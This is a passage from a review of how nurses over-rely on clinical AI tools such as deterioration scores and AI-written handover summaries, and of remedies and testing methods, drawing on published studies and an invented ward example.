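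Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an AI's answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In its five studies with 731 laypeople, as *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises them, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. *AI Watchdog* also reports that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution, and less still when they saw all of it. If a tool showed its full drug-dose calculation, a nurse could check it line by line.

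Explanations of deterioration scores probably expose falsely high scores more easily than falsely low ones. If the screen shows that low oxygen accounts for most of the high score at bed 5, the night nurse can compare the reading with the patient's usual level in a few seconds. At bed 2, an explanation could do harm because it would accurately list the man's normal pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate but omit his grey skin and worsening pain, which the model has no data on.

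Reading explanations takes time even when every score is right. A nurse who spends 20 seconds reading the explanation for each of five patients every two hours will spend ten minutes of a 12-hour shift on this.

### Judgement first

In a judgement-first design, the user commits to an answer before the software reveals the AI's. *Do as AI say*, which reports experiments with physicians, suggests why this might help. Physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss wrong advice, possibly because it anchored them to a diagnosis and led them to look for features that fitted it. With a judgement-first tool, a nurse examines a wound and records its stage before the AI can influence what she looks for.

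Asking for the user's judgement first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt quick acceptance of an output. Others make the user wait for the output or consider why it might be wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs with 199 laypeople. Participants who used these designs over-relied on the AI significantly less than those who received its output with a simple explanation. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* notes that the designs also reduced reliance on correct output, so part of the effect was general wariness.

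The benefit was larger on average for people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* cites a later experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who enjoy such thinking less. During a night shift, a nurse's willingness to think hard may depend as much on how the shift is going as on her personality.

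Forcing designs are also unpopular. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which stricter designs produced better decisions but lower usability ratings, and warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. A manufacturer that chose between two designs by their SUS scores might therefore reject the safer one.

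Having nurses record their own judgement before they see the AI's suits scheduled assessments. A nurse changing a dressing is already looking at the wound and has to record its stage anyway, so entering her own label before seeing the classifier's adds only a few seconds. If the two labels disagree, the software can highlight this, and she can look again or ask a wound specialist. She could enter any label just to reveal the AI's, but the hospital could detect this from the times in the log.

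An emergency alert is different because it is meant to tell the nurse about something she may not have noticed. If a patient is losing blood while she is with someone else, she may have no assessment of him to enter when his score passes the threshold. Holding back the alert until she has one would delay help. The software could send the alert at once but ask for her own assessment at the bedside before showing the predicted cause or a recommended treatment.

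At the start of the shift, the software could also hide deterioration scores below the threshold until the nurse has seen each patient and recorded how worried she is. She would then record her concern about the man in bed 2 before seeing his low score. This would take about four minutes a shift, at 15 seconds per patient and three rounds. The evidence for recording a judgement first does not come from bedside nurses, so this design still needs to be tested with them.

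### What the screen shows

Showing the trend in the raw data makes a score easier to check. If the heart rate beside a patient's score has risen from 87 to 125 over six hours, the nurse can see that something has changed. But the extra information has to be meaningful to her. The physicians and nurses who tested a risk display in outpatient cancer care asked its designers to remove the percentage change in the score. A trend also shows only what staff have recorded, so guessed breathing rates would look reassuringly steady.

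A range shows how uncertain a prediction is. A nurse may treat a risk of 8% as a fact, whereas she can see from a range of 2% to 30% that the model has little information to work with. If the protocol requires a call at 20%, the hospital has to write a rule for ranges that cross that threshold so that she knows whether to call. The range also reflects only the uncertainty that the model can calculate. A patient whose vital signs are typical of patients who recover could have a narrow range around a low risk, even if the model lacks information that would change the prediction.

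Some tools withhold a prediction when they are likely to be wrong. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model called COMPOSER. To reduce false alarms, the model labels a case "indeterminate" if data are missing or the patient is unlike those it learned from. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced COMPOSER alerts for nurses. In-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 17% in relative terms, according to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the alerts, or of the "indeterminate" label in particular, from other changes over the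 period.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested what clinicians do when an AI withholds its prediction. The 259 participants all treated hospital patients. Most were physicians, the rest were physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and none were bedside nurses. Each participant read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, one group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of wrong predictions.

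| For conditions where the AI was wrong or deferred | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some participants took a deferral to mean the patient did not have the condition, despite having ticked a box to confirm otherwise. The conditions for which the AI showed a prediction may also have come to mind more easily. Among participants who had used decision-support tools at work, the rate of missed treatments was two percentage points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points among those who had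 not. Experience with AI may not explain this difference, because the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

The experiment tested deferral under favourable conditions, because the software used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A tool in real use would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it would hide more correct predictions or show more incorrect ones.

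For a deterioration score, missed cases matter most. If the tool leaves a patient's score blank because the last breathing rate is hours old, the nurse could assume the patient is fine. It would be safer to display "no score: count breathing rate" and move the patient up the list instead of down. Counting takes about a minute and brings the nurse to the bedside, where she can see other warning signs, such as grey skin.

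Fewer alerts would leave nurses more time to check the ones that remain, but raising the alert threshold removes some true alerts along with the false ones. Changing when alerts appear avoids part of this trade-off. The software could alert once for each patient and again only if the score rises further. It could also delay a routine pressure-injury reminder until the nurse next opens that patient's record, but it should not delay an alert for bleeding. A hospital that changes the timing has to measure how late nurses reach the patients who needed them, as well as how many alerts nurses receive.

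### Warnings

A warning is the easiest remedy to implement. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants played the part of clinicians. They classified images of coloured cells as positive or negative for an invented disease by deciding which colour was more common. In the AI-assisted part, the AI labelled 60 images and got ten wrong, always on the same kind of image. The task was easy and the errors were visible. Participants were university students in the first experiment and members of the public recruited online in the other two, and none were recruited as clinicians.

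| Experiment | Participants | Warning | Errors where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 students | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| | | "80% correct" | 20% |
| | | None | 29% |
| 2 | 198 online | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% |
| | | None | 30% |
| 3 | 243 online | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% |
| | | None | 35% |
| | | Worked without AI | 4% |

The first two experiments support the use of warnings. In the first, students told that 20% of recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than those told nothing, although the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the assisted images. They did no worse on images where the AI was right, so the warning did not simply make them reject its advice. Being told that 80% of recommendations were correct had no clear effect. Students who received no warning estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%,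 but an overall error rate does not identify which outputs to doubt, and they still followed the AI more often than those who were warned.

The third experiment repeated the second and added a group who worked without AI. While the AI was on, the warning made no significant difference, and both assisted groups made about eight times as many errors as the group without AI. After the researchers switched the AI off, the unwarned group still made the AI's mistake on 24% of the relevant images, while the warned group made it on 15% and the group that had never used the AI made it on 6%. The warning may therefore prevent people from learning the tool's errors more reliably than it prevents them from following those errors while using it. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' simulation also did worse when given wrong findings than when working without AI, even though they had been warned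 to double-check.

Hospitals could still use the results on wording. A vendor could say that its score misses one in five deteriorations instead of saying that it detects 80%. A specific warning would probably help more, because nurses would know which patients to check more closely. They can read "This score often misses infection after bowel surgery" in a few seconds and see that it applies to the man in bed 2, whereas "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to all five patients.

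### Training

The best evidence on what nurses do after AI training is about their documentation. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) covers 87 nurses who answer alerts from such a system at a Romanian university hospital. Auditors selected ten responses per nurse at random and checked them against five duties in the hospital's procedure. The nurse had to record that she had verified the output, name the tool and its version, and report implausible output. She also had to note that she had told the patient about the AI's part when an alert changed the patient's care, and she could never send patient data to an unapproved AI tool. A nurse passed only if she met every duty that applied.

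Of the 37 nurses who had attended a course of at least four hours on AI law, data protection and hospital policy, 26 passed (70%), compared with 18 of the other 50 (36%). The nurses were not randomly assigned to the course, and when Tănase and colleagues weighted the groups to make them more comparable, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Even a clear difference would not have shown that training improved decisions. A nurse could pass the audit by writing that she had verified a score, even if the score was wrong and she believed it. The audit also drew its cases from the alert log, so it missed any patient whose falsely low score raised no alert. The course may well have taught nurses to follow the procedure, which is useful when a hospital investigates an error, but nurses can follow the procedure and still miss errors.

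Training could instead be practice with feedback. Participants in the written-diagnosis experiment got feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong advice. Choudhury and colleagues found that average trust fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale over the 21 cases, and it fell in only one of the two sets of cases. Every participant received feedback, so they could not tell whether it had helped. The feedback showed that the AI was often wrong, but each case described a different patient, so participants may have learned little about recognising the next wrong diagnosis.

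Teaching nurses more about the clinical task may work better than teaching them about AI. In the German experiment, staff with wound-care training accepted fewer wrong labels, although they had chosen that training themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from AI support when it comes with training in AI. In *NAIL-G*, Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues (2026) propose a curriculum for nurses that includes critical judgement, verification and the confidence to raise concerns about unsafe systems, but they have not yet evaluated it.

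No trial appears to have randomly assigned nurses to AI training and then measured how much wrong and correct output they accepted. A hospital could run a small one by training a random half of its nurses a month before the rest and testing both groups on the same simulated cases in between. The trial would cost little beyond the nurses' time, which is already the main expense of training. A four-hour course for 1,000 nurses takes 4,000 hours, or about 333 twelve-hour shifts.

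### Time to check and permission to disagree

More time should help if nurses follow wrong output because they are too busy to check it. Tajima lists mental load and the effort of checking among the main influences on over-reliance, but the experimental evidence on time is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of the earlier experiment with 28 pathology experts. On average, the AI's prediction influenced an expert's final estimate nearly as much as the estimate that expert had made alone two weeks before. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, which fits the earlier finding that time pressure made the bias more severe but not more frequent. The paper also cites studies from other fields that disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less.

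In the earlier example with 114 alerts in 40 days, checking each alert for ten minutes would take a 25-bed ward only about half an hour a day on average. However, the checks come when the nurse is already helping someone else, so the hospital needs a second person who can take over, which a relaxed target for answering alerts would not provide.

A right to override without penalty helps only nurses who already think the score is wrong. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a Romanian survey of 239 nurses, found that the group that resisted AI had the strongest intention to override and felt least safe speaking up in their teams. This suggests that protection might even reduce unnecessary overrides, but conflicts over alerts could equally have made these nurses feel less safe.

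Hospitals can make alerts easier to override by letting the nurse choose a reason from a short list, such as "usual oxygen level for this patient". If the form takes longer than an unnecessary call to the outreach team, she has an incentive to make the call. The hospital also has to accept that nurses will sometimes override a correct alert, but it can limit the danger by asking for a second opinion when the alert concerns something that could kill the patient within hours, if someone is available to give it.

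### The remedies compared

Most of the direct evidence on decisions comes from people other than bedside nurses.

| Remedy | Evidence in nurses | Evidence in others | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | No significant effect when added to a prediction, mostly in nursing students | No significant further gain for neurosurgeons; less over-reliance among laypeople only when checking was easier than the task | Reading time; possible false reassurance |
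| Judgement first | No experiment known | Less over-reliance among 199 laypeople; no reduction in bias among 373 people judging psychiatric risk | Less use of correct output; lower usability ratings; delay if used for emergencies |
| "Not enough data" as an output | Fewer sepsis deaths after nurses began receiving alerts from a tool with this output, but its own effect is unknown | 55% correct decisions, against 50% with wrong predictions and 62% without AI, among physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners | More missed treatments than without AI |
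| Fewer alerts | Survey only: alert fatigue goes with a stronger intention to override | Radiologists in two of three departments abandoned AI input that was burdensome to weigh | More missed deteriorations if the hospital raises the threshold |
| Warnings | No experiment known | Fewer adopted errors in two experiments with students and laypeople; no significant effect during AI use in a third | Seconds to read |
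| Training | Better documentation after a course, but not significantly so after weighting; effect on decisions unknown | Suggestions of greater benefit when physicians receive AI training | At least four hours per nurse for the Romanian course |
| Time to check and a protected right to override | Survey only: nurses who resist AI feel least safe to speak up | Larger errors under time pressure, but no more frequent ones, among 28 pathology experts | Cover for the nurse; time to record a reason; some correct alerts overridden |

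## How should AI-written summaries and chat assistants be tested with nurses?

Testers can compare a deterioration score, which is a single number, with what later happened to the patient. A handover summary may contain thirty separate statements, and a nurse who correctly accepts most of them can still pass on the one mistake that harms the patient. Tests of written output therefore have to trace individual facts from the record, through the AI's text, to what the nurse says and does.

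### What changes when the output is text

Testers have to check that an AI's summary contains the facts the next nurse needs and that each statement is true. They can't mark it against a single correct answer, because two experienced nurses would write different handovers for the same patient, and both could be good.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented information. Omissions may be even more common than this suggests, because a summary doesn't show what it left out and readers can report only the omissions they notice.

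False statements are at least visible, but they read as smoothly as true ones. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from a simulated primary care record. The AI wrote that a patient's diabetes medicine was increased because the disease was getting worse, but according to the record, it was increased because the patient had tolerated the lower dose. Both are ordinary reasons for raising a dose, so a reader could not spot the error without opening the record. Fluent wording may also make people more prone to automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

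An AI tool may also respond differently each time it gets the same input. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, describe tests of the system that 86 operating room nurses had rated 4.32 out of 5. Its developers ran four standard scenarios 20 times each, and the system completed 19, 18, 17 and 18 of the runs. At those rates, a tester who tried each scenario once would have about a 65% chance of seeing no failures.

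### A handover with two errors

Suppose the man in bed 2 has a drain in his abdomen and is allergic to penicillin. The night nurse receives this invented AI summary:

> The patient is a 68-year-old man, three days after bowel surgery. His pain is controlled with regular paracetamol and morphine as needed. His vital signs are stable. Drain output was 38 ml in the last 12 hours. He is on sips of water only. Blood tests are due at 6 am.

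| Essential fact in the record | In the summary | Where the nurse could find it | Possible harm if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel surgery three days ago | Correct | Record, patient | Misses the main risk |
| Penicillin allergy with throat swelling | Missing | Wristband, medicines chart, patient | He receives a penicillin for his infection |
| 380 ml of cloudy fluid from the drain in 12 hours | "38 ml" | Drain bottle, fluid chart | Nobody suspects a leak from the bowel |
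| Sips of water only | Correct | Record, sign at the bed | He eats too early |
| Blood tests at 6 am | Correct | Record | Late results |

The summary gets three of the five facts right, but the 60% score is a poor measure of the danger because either error could kill the patient. The nurse will probably discover the wrong drain figure when she looks at the bottle. She won't discover the missing allergy at the bedside unless she checks his wristband or asks him. Hours later, the surgeon may phone to ask whether the patient has any allergies, and she could glance at the summary and wrongly say no.

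To build a test, two experienced nurses could read real records with the names removed, separately list what the next shift must know, and then settle their differences. The list depends on the patient's situation. For example, a penicillin allergy matters more than usual when the patient may soon need antibiotics.

To find realistic errors to seed, testers first need to run the tool many times on the same records. If it drops the allergy from one draft in ten, 30 drafts give a 96% chance of seeing the omission at least once. Published lists of errors can suggest others. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, lists seven categories, including wrong allergy information, missing instructions and contradictions between sections. Reviewers in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter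 summaries* found a negative examination reported as positive, and paracetamol reported as given when a doctor had ordered it but the patient never received it.

Testers should then save the chosen texts so that every nurse in a group reads the same words. One group gets the correct summary, another gets the version with errors, and a third works from the record alone. The third group is needed because people leave things out too. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions, but physicians writing the same notes by hand had left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases.

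Each nurse takes over the simulated patient, works for half an hour with the usual interruptions, answers a call from the surgeon and hands over aloud to a colleague. The testers record:

- which errors she caught, whether she corrected the text or acted on the true fact
- which errors she passed on to the surgeon or the next nurse
- which correct statements she wrongly changed
- how long she spent checking, and which parts of the record she opened

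Suppose 20 nurses get the summary with errors, and 15 catch the drain figure but only five catch the missing allergy. If 16 of the 20 nurses who worked from the record alone told the surgeon about the allergy, the faulty summary reduced the number who passed on the warning by 11.

No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors nurses catch in AI-written summaries. The closest is *CARE* (2026), which tested software that flags facts missing from medical summaries. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, and the share of true omissions found during their reviews ranged from 20% to 76%. When the software was on, that share included omissions that only the software had flagged. Even with its help, the clinicians removed or rewrote only 56% of the invented sentences. Three people are too few for a useful average, but the range shows that a hospital cannot assume one careful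 reader will find as many omissions as another.

### When nurses rate the text

Researchers often ask nurses to rate AI-written text without testing what they would do with it. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports on a conference talk by two nurse leaders from a children's hospital in Dallas. The talk was based on *Pediatric Nurses’ Perceptions of the Quality and Usefulness of Clinical Summaries* (2025), in which three nurses scored AI-generated and physician-written summaries for 117 surgical patients on nine qualities. The AI summaries scored significantly higher overall and did better on seven qualities, including being thorough, organised and useful. The two exceptions were accuracy and being up to date, which matter most for a child who has just come out of surgery.

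The raters' agreement was only fair on five qualities and slight on the other four. The AI's text also scored better for being succinct, but one of the presenters said it takes longer to read because it spells out the surgeons' abbreviations. This is a good reason to time nurses' reading as well as ask for their opinions. The study is evidence that nurses may find such summaries clearer, but not that they would make better decisions with them, and Hagland notes that the talk offered no evidence of better patient outcomes.

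The nurses used a questionnaire designed for documents that physicians write. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) argues that raters of AI summaries must also look for omissions and invented content, and provides a form for doing so. *Development and validation of the Nursing Process Evaluation Tool (NPET)* provides a form for rating AI-generated nursing documentation. Better forms make ratings more informative, provided that raters can check what they are rating against the patient's record. But a nurse who has just taken over five patients reads a summary to find out what to do next, not to look for faults as a rater knows to do.

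Users can rate an AI tool highly even when it makes frequent errors. El Arab and colleagues describe a chatbot for educating patients with gastric cancer that scored 91.9 out of 100 for usability among 28 test users, although only 82% of its answers were accurate in the last round of development. In another study they reviewed, AI answers to questions about dialysis scored higher than nurses' answers, but the scoring favored explicit, structured justification, so a nurse who gave a correct one-line answer would have lost points.

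Averages can also hide the worst texts. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, fifteen surgeons rated AI summaries of hospital stays. The researchers considered the mean correctness rating of 3.56 good enough for drafts that a clinician would check, but 17 of the 150 ratings were the lowest possible.

### AI-drafted handovers in three hospitals

The largest study of nurses using such a tool in routine work comes from Taiwan. In *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system at three hospitals that drafts most of the handover document from the patient's record for the nurse to revise and confirm. Average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes in September 2024, before the tool, to 1.2–2.5 minutes in the three months after.

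The raw averages fell by about two minutes, but the researchers' statistical model gives a difference of about one minute, and the baseline covers only one month. Even one minute per document adds up to many hours across a hospital. Chen and colleagues estimate that the tool saved 474 to 981 hours a month. That may be too low, because they multiplied the time saved by the number of inpatients rather than the number of documents. Nurses completed about 107,000 handover documents in October alone, and saving a minute on each would save nearly 1,800 hours.

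Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. Many nurses were clearly reading the text, but the researchers did not record what the nurses changed, so an edit could have corrected a dangerous error or just replaced a word. At one hospital, the share of drafts that night-shift nurses edited fell from 80% in October to 60% in November. The drafts may have improved, or the nurses may have begun to check less. A hospital could find out which by comparing a sample of unedited drafts with the records.

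During development, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The team told it to use only the data provided, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable and now displays vital signs directly. The same solution would work for the drain in bed 2, since software can copy a number without rewriting it.

The tool also drafts nursing recommendations, including priorities and what to monitor, in a field that nurses used to fill in themselves. This goes beyond summarising into the responding step of clinical judgement. Time logs can't show whether nurses still form their own plan. A test could ask half the nurses to write down their main concern about the patient before they see the draft, then compare the two groups' final recommendations.

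Other documentation tools turn a nurse's speech into notes. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* describes earlier findings as mixed. One study found savings of up to 6.1 minutes per documentation scenario compared with typing, while many others found no significant effect. A nurse who dictates a note at least starts with her own account of the patient, so she can check the text against it.

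### Chat assistants

With a chat assistant, the answer also depends on how the nurse asks. One nurse might ask which antibiotics treat an infection after bowel surgery, and another might add that the patient is allergic to penicillin. Testers who supply the question do part of the nurse's work for her, so they should give her a patient and a problem, let her write her own questions, and record what she asked, checked and decided. They can seed an error by replacing the answer to a predictable question, such as one about a maximum dose, with a saved wrong answer.

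ASU News' *ASU students evaluate agentic AI nurse assist's know-how* describes nursing students at Arizona State University questioning an assistant called Avery about a fictional patient, a 35-year-old woman with an acute kidney injury. The exercise is part of a year-long evaluation, and the college has not yet published results. The college has given Avery the lectures and readings from its nursing course and will grade the assistant as it grades students. If the questions come from the same material, a good grade will show that Avery can reproduce the course, but not how it handles a patient who differs from what the course describes.

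The head of Drive Health, which makes Avery and is a partner in the project, told ASU News that he hopes the evaluation will show Avery is "noninferior" to human nurses at time-consuming tasks. Showing this would require comparing Avery with nurses on the same tasks, using a margin fixed in advance. Even then, a knowledge test would not show whether nurses recognise Avery's wrong answers. The students could provide some evidence on this if the college included a few wrong answers and recorded which ones the students accepted.

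Interviews suggest that nurses expect to keep checking what AI tools produce. The 17 nurses in *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), all familiar with language models, were willing to use them for low-risk, standardised tasks but not to let them replace clinical judgement. Nurses interviewed for *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education* said that patients' questions to a chatbot created extra work, because nurses had to review the conversations, correct answers that didn't fit the patient and add what was missing. One said that if nurses forgot to check afterwards, patients might be left with the wrong information.

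### Agents that carry out several steps

An agent is software that pursues a goal in several steps, choosing later steps based on what it finds. It might phone a patient, ask about medicines, and pass the call to a nurse if an answer is worrying. El Arab and colleagues searched for such systems in nursing and related work and found 28 reports. Only 13 clearly described a system that took several steps, changed course in response to new information, and then used an outside resource, acted on its surroundings or handed over to someone. Four of the 13 described robots that were tested without nurses or patients. Only two evaluated nurses and AI working together live.

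One of the two was a randomised trial at an outpatient reception that analysed 2,164 patients. Patients talked mainly to an audio chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the software detected an uncertain answer. Satisfaction averaged 3.91 with the chatbot and nurse, against 3.39 with nurses alone. But the software failed to flag six of 40 answers that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. A nurse who sees only flagged answers can't catch the ones the software misses, so tests should include a sample of unflagged answers.

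In the other live study, an AI voice system made 1,606 calls to prepare patients for procedures. It gave approved instructions, collected answers and passed on concerns, and a registered nurse reviewed and signed off every call. The researchers estimated that this took 8.9 minutes of nursing time per patient, compared with 20 minutes for the usual method. They based the 8.9 minutes on the times at which nurses signed reports, leaving out gaps of 40 minutes or more, while the 20 minutes was the nurses' own estimate. The study had no comparison group during the same period.

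A mistake early in an agent's work can affect every later step. If each of five steps goes right 98% of the time, all five go right only about 90% of the time. Testers could introduce an error at the first step, for example by having the agent record that a patient takes no blood thinners when he said he does. They could then check whether the nurse notices the error in the transcript or only in the final report, and whether she can still stop the agent or undo its actions. None of the 28 reports evaluated what happens after an AI error harms someone, such as how staff respond or how the patient can seek redress.

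### Is review by a nurse a safeguard?

Hospitals that use these tools commonly rely on a nurse to check the text, but the evidence that checking helps comes mainly from physicians. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) was a pilot randomised trial in which 17 eye doctors wrote documents for simulated patients. Experts rated the unedited AI drafts lowest, but after the doctors' review, the drafts were better on most measures than documents that doctors had written alone. In the emergency department study, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never had. Five of the six physicians removed these errors, and the least experienced left them in.

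Reviewing AI drafts also offsets some of the time they save. Takayama and colleagues found that doctors with AI drafts finished discharge summaries 59 seconds faster and referrals 53 seconds slower, though neither difference was statistically significant. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts about as good as their own work, but the drafts saved no time because the physicians still had to verify everything. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts a vendor's claim of five minutes saved per patient visit with a study of the same product that found savings of about 46 seconds.

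Nurses at the Taiwanese hospitals spent between 1 and 2.2 minutes per patient reviewing, revising and confirming. These times are approximate, because AI generation accounts for 13% of the reported total in every hospital, shift and month, which suggests that the researchers calculated the split rather than measured it. The clinicians in *CARE* needed about eight seconds for each sentence of the source document. At that speed, a nurse who did nothing else in that time could check between eight and 16 sentences of the record. Checking all of a 60-sentence record would take eight minutes, about twice as long as nurses took to write the handover before the tool was introduced.

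The comparison is rough and unfair to a nurse who has looked after the patient all day. She emptied the drain herself, so she can see that 38 ml is wrong without opening the record. The nurse who takes over would need to check the record or the patient to find the error. Review before handover is therefore a better safeguard than review after it. But even the day nurse may not notice that the allergy is missing, since nobody has prescribed an antibiotic on her shift. Before the tool, she would have searched the record to write the handover and might have found the allergy then, but the tool saves time partly by reducing that reading.

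A short, fixed check is more realistic than asking nurses to verify everything. If nurses compared four high-risk items, such as allergies, drains, overdue medicines and resuscitation status, with the record, and each took 15 seconds, the check would add one minute per patient. That would use up the smaller estimate of the time saved in Taiwan and half of the larger one. Software could display these items directly from the record, as the Taiwanese hospitals do with vital signs. It could also check the text for missing items, but this is less reliable. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), two models tested on artificial handover notes found about three-quarters of the missing safety items, so nurses would still have to check for omissions themselves.

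## How is a tool judged once it is in use on the ward?

A simulation can show what nurses do with a wrong score, but only live use shows how often the score is wrong for a particular hospital's patients and whether those patients do better when nurses use the tool. A careful hospital checks both in stages. It first runs the tool without showing anyone the output, then lets one or two wards use it under supervision, and then compares wards that have the tool with wards that don't. It keeps checking for as long as nurses use the tool.

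### Silent mode and a supervised start

In silent mode, a tool scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. The hospital later compares the scores with what happened to the patients. Local results can be much worse than the maker's, because hospitals differ in their patients, record-keeping and definitions of an illness.

The best-known example is a sepsis model from Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. For every 1,000 stays, it would have raised about 180 alerts, of which 22 (12%) were for patients with sepsis, and missed another 44 patients who had it, two-thirds of the total. NEJM Journal Watch cites the study among the mixed results of warning systems that use physiological measurements. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began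 advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, so the 2021 figures don't describe the current version. They are still a good reason to test a tool in silent mode, which can reveal such results before any nurse receives an alert.

A silent run has to last long enough to include enough deteriorations to estimate a score's detection rate reliably. A 25-bed ward where patients deteriorate on 2% of patient-days has about 20 deteriorations in 40 days. If the score detects 16 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Five such wards would have about 100 deteriorations in the same time, and detecting 80 of them would narrow the range to about 71% to 87%.

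The hospital should also check when each alert would have arrived. If nurses had called for help before 10 of the 16 true alerts, the tool could have helped at most six patients, whatever its accuracy. The hospital can also use the silent period to measure how quickly nurses act without the tool. It will need that baseline for comparison later and can't collect it once every ward has the scores.

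Silent mode tests the algorithm and its data supply, but nurses become involved only when a ward starts to see the output. During a supervised start, someone from the project team should be on the ward at night as well as by day, and nurses should know whom to call when a score looks wrong. The hospital should decide beforehand what would make it stop using the tool.

Mikkonen and colleagues describe one small live study, on the 40-bed Canadian ward where nursing staff used the program with green, yellow and red messages. Staff ordered investigations and contacted senior doctors sooner with the program, though both differences only just reached statistical significance. The study met 56% of the criteria on the quality checklist, the highest share among the eight studies in the review.

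### What early live studies leave out

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for studies at this early stage. It lists what researchers should publish so that readers can judge a study, but it sets no standard that the tool must meet. Several of its 17 AI-specific items concern the tool's users. Researchers should describe who the users were, whether they used the tool as intended, how often they agreed with it, and what a usability evaluation found. Researchers should also report algorithm errors, malfunctions and user errors, along with any consequences for patients.

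Such a report on the night nurse's deterioration score would give the number of nurses, their experience, how often they opened the score, and how often it matched their own concern about a patient. It would also describe any shift on which the scores froze or a nurse misread one.

Most published studies fall far short of this. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* checked six live studies, most of them about taking patients off ventilators, and the median study met 3.5 of the guideline's 17 items. None reported whether any errors had occurred. One described its users, and two assessed usability and agreement between people and the tool. Three of the six were published before the guideline came out in 2022, so their researchers could not have followed it.

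These gaps make the results hard to interpret. In one of the studies, only a quarter of the intensive care physicians said they used the tool regularly. If a tool like that has no measurable effect, the algorithm may be poor or the physicians may not have looked at it. Three of the six studies found significant improvements, but most of the six did not report whether clinicians had acted on the recommendations. The review describes the habits of physicians and patients' relatives, so it provides evidence about how researchers report live studies but little evidence about nurses.

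### CONCERN

The most favourable large trial of a tool for nurses tested CONCERN, an early warning system developed by Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues. Most deterioration scores rely on vital signs and blood tests, but CONCERN looks for evidence in the record that nurses are worried. In CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, says that a worried nurse, for example, takes vital signs more often than usual, or in the middle of the night when staff try not to disturb patients, and gives more as-needed medicines.

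Nurses also write comments beside the vital signs, but colleagues rarely read them, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. The model turns these patterns into an hourly score. Doctors and nurses see the score in the patient's record as green, yellow or red, and it does not interrupt them.

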